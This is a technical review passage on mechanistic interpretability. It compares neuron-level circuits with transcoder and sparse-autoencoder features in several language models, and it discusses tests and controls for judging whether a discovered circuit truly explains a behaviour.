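Arora and colleagues tested neuron circuits on the subject-verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used for sparse feature circuits. They chose neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of sentences per task, then tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. When they chose the neurons with RelP, keeping about 200 and setting the others to their average values preserved almost all of the behaviour, and ablating those 200 removed almost all of it.

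These neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes. Neuron circuits were also competitive with SAE circuits in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The scores are averages over many sentences, so they don't show that every sentence relies on the same neurons.

The team also tested the connections by starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and keeping about 10% of the possible edges, which preserved more than 80% of the behaviour. Edges based only on direct effects worked better than edges that included effects through other MLP neurons.

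To test whether people could interpret such circuits, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they found 257 important neurons, then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder.

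Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch most answers from the capital to the state.

The interventions are good evidence that these neurons affect the answer, but the diagram is tidy largely because the researchers selected the neurons by hand. They left out more than 200 of the neurons they had traced, and also excluded 12 that were active on every task. Some labels are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un".

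Labels were a bigger problem in arithmetic. For each last digit, Arora and colleagues found neurons whose attributions distinguished sums ending in that digit from other sums. One neuron contributed almost exclusively to sums ending in 1, but its automatic label, based on general text, was about the word "and" before lists. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

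### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons and transcoders give similar circuits, they may share many units. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for individual neurons in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can have a large negative activation, which happens when u is negative. When the activation is large in magnitude, the neuron responds mainly to the direction of the sum of its two input weight vectors if the activation is positive, and of their difference if it is negative. The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

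A transcoder feature is called a neuron feature if its encoder resembles one of a neuron's input directions and its decoder resembles the same neuron's output direction. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. A feature whose encoder matches one neuron and whose decoder matches another does not qualify.

The table shows results for five of the transcoders at a threshold of 0.7. "Early" and "late" are averages over the first and second halves of the model.

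| Model | Share of late dictionary | Share of active features, early | Share of active features, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |

In eight of the 13 transcoders, neuron features made up 48–59% of late activity. These figures depend on the threshold and the layers chosen. With a threshold of 0.6 and a single layer two thirds of the way through each model, they ranged from 38% to 83%.

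Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but on average fire more than ten times as often as other features. This helps reconcile the result with Ye and colleagues' finding that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons. In attribution graphs for eight of nine transcoders, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in roughly the last third of the layers.

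A neuron feature isn't an exact copy of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder may pick out part of what a neuron does.

### Features that recur across seeds

Shabalin and Piotrowski next trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in random seed, all on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with a similar encoder and decoder. That layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each neuron's two signs are counted separately.

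| Features in dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 94% of neuron features recurred, and 78% of recurring features were neuron features. A dictionary about 30 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many recurring features. Most of the additional features were therefore specific to one training run.

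JumpReLU transcoders gave a very different result. Of about 262,000 features, some 67,000 recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features recurred without matching a neuron, and the researchers don't know what they represent. Paulo and Belrose compared ReLU and TopK SAEs and found that recurrence depends on the selection rule in SAEs too.

Some features may also be unstable because training changed them little. In the TopK transcoders, neuron features moved far from their random starting directions, but the other features' trained encoders still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their initial encoders. Lim and colleagues found that SAE features were more likely to recur when the SAEs were trained on more text, at least when 64 or 128 features were active at a time. Longer training might therefore make more transcoder features recur, although Shabalin and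 Piotrowski did not test this.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE features that don't recur individually from one run to another can still describe a shared region of activation space. They reproduced this on an artificial dataset in which some true features occupied several dimensions. They also pooled features from several runs into a more stable SAE without reducing the variance it explained. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not look for such shared regions in transcoders, so their results don't rule them out.

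### Which features reflect the model's computation

In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features alone matched the MLP block's Jacobian about as well as the whole transcoder did, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The other features together reached only about 0.05. This is evidence that neuron features account for most of the transcoder's mechanistic faithfulness, but the Jacobian only describes how the block responds to small changes in its input. Olah also doesn't expect even a good transcoder to match the Jacobian exactly.

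Ablation results in arithmetic are less clear. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the layer's output. The decoders of 63 of these features closely match a neuron's, and the other 24 match less well.

| Ablated units | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
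| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matching features | 75.2% |

Ablating the other 24 features alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of incomplete training. But ablating them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%. The 24 features therefore seem to matter when the others are missing, perhaps because they carry some of the same information.

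### Predicting the next token and rebuilding activations

For a direct comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer, usually 32 to 128, and set the rest to zero. Without any correction, this badly disrupted Gemma 3 4B. They then trained a linear map for each layer that adjusts the output of the remaining neurons:

corrected output = W × (output of the remaining neurons) + b

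Across the models tested, predictions stayed closer to the original model's with this correction than with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs much better.

The two results are compatible because later layers may not use all of an MLP's output. Suppose the output is (3, 4) and later layers use only the first number. A substitute that outputs (3, 0) leaves the prediction unchanged despite a normalised squared error of 16/25, or 0.64, while one that outputs (2, 4) changes the prediction with an error of only 0.04. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

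But the comparison was uneven. The researchers trained the neurons' correction partly to match the original model's predictions, but evaluated the transcoders without a similar correction. In the joint review by five organisations, further training of that kind had brought skip transcoders closer to the original model. The test therefore shows that a few active neurons retain most of the information the model uses for its predictions, but it doesn't show that they would outperform transcoders given a similar correction.

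With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders gave attribution graphs with higher replacement scores than the pruned neurons did, but TopK transcoders did not.

### Word pairs and other specific concepts

Another test measured how well single neurons and single transcoder features detect properties of text, using 113 tasks on subjects such as sentiment, programming languages and facts. The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random text with the property than to one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. In all eight models, the best neuron had a higher average AUC than the best transcoder feature, by 0.011 to 0.071.

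The tasks on which transcoders did better were consistently about detecting word pairs, so the researchers tested 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of several models. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B still reached an average AUC of 0.988, which would normally suggest that they represent the pairs well. For each pair, the researchers then took the best single unit and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair.

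| Model and units | Pair present in the top text |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Gemma Scope transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Matryoshka TopK transcoder | 21.7% |

A Matryoshka transcoder is trained to work with parts of its dictionary as well as the whole. The two Qwen transcoders had similar AUCs, so the probe scores did not reveal the large difference between them.

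In the test, dictionaries have a large advantage for rare, specific concepts, although its size depends on how the dictionary was trained. The test also weakens the neurons' lead on the other 113 tasks. A neuron can help distinguish two sets of texts by responding to something that differs between them, even if it doesn't represent the property that separates them.

### Strong and weak activations

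Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when both were judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable when judged across the full range of activations. They tested this by giving a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asking which unit another excerpt belonged to.

One example shows how a transcoder can separate a neuron's meanings. Gemma 3 4B correctly translates the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, one of the neurons involved responds to both "red" and "transparent", another responds to colours in general, and a third responds to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "red". None of them represents only the colour red. A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The decoder of one was approximately this combination of four neurons' output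 directions:

0.68 × red/transparent neuron + 0.38 × colour neuron + 0.15 × a third neuron + 0.09 × a fourth

The combination had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the red/transparent neuron alone. Not every dictionary brought an improvement, since the feature matching the red/transparent neuron in the Gemma Scope transcoder kept both of the neuron's meanings.

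The case for dictionaries is also stronger in early layers, where neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes in attribution graphs. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in these layers may be more polysemantic. In late layers and for strong activations, neurons are a serious alternative, and new dictionaries should have to outperform them.

The case for neurons may be even stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small MLPs. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons. A typical transcoder has 262,144 features, slightly fewer than two per neuron (one for each sign). When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on one such layer, its features matched only 25.6% of the neurons. They recommend using a transcoder only if it has at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders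 for mixture-of-experts models.

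## Testing whether a feature circuit explains a behaviour

Whether a circuit consists of neurons or dictionary features, researchers who present one are claiming that a small part of the network produces a behaviour. Four tests bear on that claim:

- **Necessity:** removing the circuit damages the behaviour.
- **Sufficiency:** the circuit preserves the behaviour when researchers remove or replace everything else.
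- **Consistency:** the same units matter on most examples of the task.
- **Specificity:** removing the circuit damages the task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

A circuit can pass two of these tests and fail the others. Suppose a model adds two numbers using one general-purpose unit, which it needs for every task, and four of a hundred lookup units, selected according to the digits. A researcher's circuit contains all 101 units. It is necessary because the model can't add without it, and sufficient because the model can add using only those units. But most pairs of sums share only the general-purpose unit, a fifth of the units each sum uses, so the circuit isn't consistent. It isn't specific either, because the circuit for naming capital cities also contains the general-purpose unit, and removing that circuit stops the model from adding too.

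### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

Li and Subramani measured necessity, consistency and specificity in five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, naming the person who receives an object, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and listed the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the units listed for at least half of its examples. They measured consistency as reuse, the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit.

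To measure necessity, they set the circuit's units to zero on 200 new examples and compared the damage with that from a random set of the same size and composition:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If these accuracies are 80%, 35% and 90%, necessity is 0.5. The specificity gap is the accuracy drop from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

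| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components recur across examples but aren't specific to a task, while neuron circuits are specific but barely recur. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

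Some of the recurrence is almost automatic, because nearly every MLP block makes the list whatever the task is. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so each example's list has about 24 places. EAP-IG gave an average of 20 to 24 of these to the model's 26 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Circuits that overlap this much can't be specific to a task. Addition was a partial exception. Removing only the components that a task's circuit didn't share with another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the models' accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

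For the same task, the two attribution methods' circuits overlap by only 23% for components and 16% for neurons. The methods disagree about more than borderline units, because removing RelP's component circuits did little more damage than removing random components. But the two methods' neuron circuits were about equally necessary despite sharing few members, so necessity alone can't determine which neurons belong in the circuit.

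### The same tests on sparse autoencoder features

One might expect dictionary features to be as consistent as components and as specific as neurons. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma-2-2B using public SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, for the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers. They followed the sparse feature circuits method, keeping the SAEs' errors fixed while removing features.

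| Measure (EAP-IG) | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Average reuse | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Reuse on addition | 4% | 41% |
| Necessity on addition, colours and science questions | 0.61–1.03 | 0.57–0.75 |
| Average specificity gap, as a share of the full model's accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average number of units in a circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits but had a tenth as many units, which was their main advantage. They were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits, and most of that difference came from the addition task. Reuse was 22% on the name task and 29% on the colour task, but only 2–5% on logic and the science questions. Component circuits had 91–100% reuse on every task, but their average specificity gap was −0.2%.

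Necessity was near zero on logic and the name task for all three kinds of unit. On logic, the model was right only 51% of the time before any features were removed, so there was little accuracy to lose. On the name task, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A circuit that keeps only recurring features can therefore omit the features that determine the answer.

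Feature splitting in larger dictionaries doesn't seem to explain the low reuse. With dictionaries four times as large, reuse was about the same on two of the three tasks and slightly lower on addition. RelP gave broadly the same pattern. The experiment covered only one model and no cross-layer transcoders. The SAEs left 6% to 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. The ablations didn't touch this part, so they may understate how much the model depends on the information the features represent.

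### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Sufficiency is hard to measure because isolating a circuit changes the inputs to its units. Suppose a unit is active when its inputs add up to more than 1, and the circuit supplies 0.7 while the rest of the model normally supplies 0.5. If researchers replace the 0.5 with zero, the unit switches off, even though the circuit contains the right connection.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this can cause the worse of two circuits to get the higher score on a standard faithfulness measure. The score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts. They judged which circuit was better on 100 other prompts, usually by how often each one gave the same answer as the full model. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher score does worse on the new prompts.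 The two circuits in a pair were always the same size, so neither could do better just by keeping more of the model.

The first test used circuits made by swapping components in and out of circuits known from earlier research, rather than circuits found with a discovery method. The score misranked some pairs of circuits in all 14 tasks. On the greater-than task, it misranked 4.4% of pairs when signals from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit. When zeros replaced them instead, it misranked 53.4%, and the better-scoring circuit in those pairs was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

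They then compared circuits found by four automatic methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. EAP is a simpler version of EAP-IG that uses a single gradient. ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which to keep. The table shows the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss from choosing the wrong circuit in brackets.

| Method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
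|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With signals from other prompts, choosing the wrong circuit usually lost only one or two percentage points, which is one or two of the 100 test prompts, so some of these reversals could be chance. The larger losses with zeros are harder to attribute to chance. Two other common scores also misranked pairs, and sometimes all three scores misranked the same pair.

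To test whether the replaced signals were responsible, Geng and colleagues restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. This reversed the ranking in 96. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which made it easier to find one that worked, but the same restoration also had to reverse the ranking on new prompts. Restored signals can supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute itself, so the researchers treat the result as a diagnosis, not as a better score. They also note that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

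Scores also depend on what counts as part of the circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared keeping only the connections a method selected with keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless researchers say which connections they kept and what replaced the rest.

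### Controls for a circuit claim

The simplest control is a random circuit of the same size, since removing a tenth of a model's components is likely to do damage whichever ones they are. The random circuit should also have the same mix of component types as the circuit being tested, because removing an MLP block can do far more damage than removing an attention head.

Another control repeats the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It proposes a formal test using randomised networks. If a method scores the trained network higher than all 20 randomised copies, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%.

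For dictionaries, the results of this control depend on the measure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which words activated them. The scores for these judgements overlapped between trained and random networks in the largest model, but random networks scored lower in the smallest models. When each occurrence of a word instead got a new random vector, scores were near chance. This suggests that a random network still passes on regularities in the text, which an SAE can turn into features that are easy to label.

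In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. A feature for a single word can therefore get a good label even in a model that has learned nothing, so more abstract features are better evidence of learning.

Two papers from 2026 also found clear differences between trained and randomised networks. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* compares dictionaries for the small language model SmolLM2-135M and a randomised copy, measuring how unevenly each dictionary's directions are arranged. The randomised network's dictionary scored close to the minimum, while the trained network's scored higher in all ten layers tested. *The Signs Were Always There* looks for concepts in a model's own coordinates instead of a learned dictionary. It found none of 175 concepts in randomised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B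 and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a randomised Mistral 7B.

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder fixed at random values, or with decoder directions kept close to random starting points. These SAEs scored similarly to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on a test of editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72). But Shi and colleagues cite a test based on the name task's known circuit, in which dictionaries with random decoder directions were much worse at controlling the model's behaviour through a few features. Tests against a known circuit may therefore detect differences that labels and general benchmarks miss.

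This control can change what a result means. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that an SAE could reveal whether a model had undergone supervised fine-tuning, with a signal about 16 standard deviations from ordinary variation between runs. A random dictionary gave an equally strong signal, so the detection, though real, wasn't evidence that the SAE's features were meaningful. The paper tested only one random dictionary, and others might work less well.

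Circuits also need testing on prompts that weren't used to find them, preferably including other kinds of prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit discovered on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, whereas a circuit discovered on either task alone was not faithful to both. A discovery method returns one circuit for whatever prompts it receives, so a good score on a mixture doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism for all the prompts.

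Finally, researchers should state what an intervention will do before they run it. In the addition graph for 36 + 59, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 9 looks like a success if any change to the last digit counts, but a prediction of 92 written beforehand would have been wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends registering analyses in advance, but exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. For attribution graphs, this suggests forming an explanation on some prompts and testing its predictions on others.

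### Whether incompatible circuits can pass every test

Even a circuit that passes these controls may not be the only explanation of the behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total. Two different algorithms also perfectly predicted the results of swapping internal values between inputs, so these interventions could not distinguish between them.

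Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found different circuits in GPT-2 for the name task. They searched for a set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and were both 100% accurate, but shared only 96 connections. Removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Both circuits therefore pass tests of necessity and sufficiency. The researchers went on to find 20 such circuits, and the number of connections common to all of them fell as they found more. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid mechanisms for the task.

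The best argument against this conclusion is that different connections can carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found 75 circuits in five Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, but those found on rare tokens generally worked on common ones and vice versa. Except in the smallest model, the connections shared by most of a model's circuits alone recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The method could also detect real differences, as it found circuits that differed in both structure and function in small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue.

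The results may be compatible because the searches were different. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search, while Chen and colleagues looked for circuits with little in common. A large network may contain many sets of connections that can do a task in isolation, including some that the full model doesn't rely on. The GPT-2 results are some evidence for this. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place, yet the model fails. Either the 96 shared connections are important, or the second circuit works only when much of the rest of the model is switched off.

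That objection is weaker against the XOR result, where both algorithms also passed intervention tests. But XOR is a very simple task, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once, at least for up to four tasks. Nobody has shown that incompatible feature circuits in a large language model can pass all four tests. The GPT-2 results cover only necessity and sufficiency, and all three studies used a network's own components or neurons, not dictionary features. The choice of dictionary is another source of alternative feature circuits, because SAEs trained with different seeds can decompose the same activations into different features.

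Rival circuits, like transcoders that skip steps, are less of a problem for predicting a behaviour than for finding out which steps the model takes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using more varied and targeted interventions to rule out rivals, and reporting all the explanations that remain. If no available intervention can distinguish between two circuits, the evidence doesn't support presenting either one as the model's mechanism.
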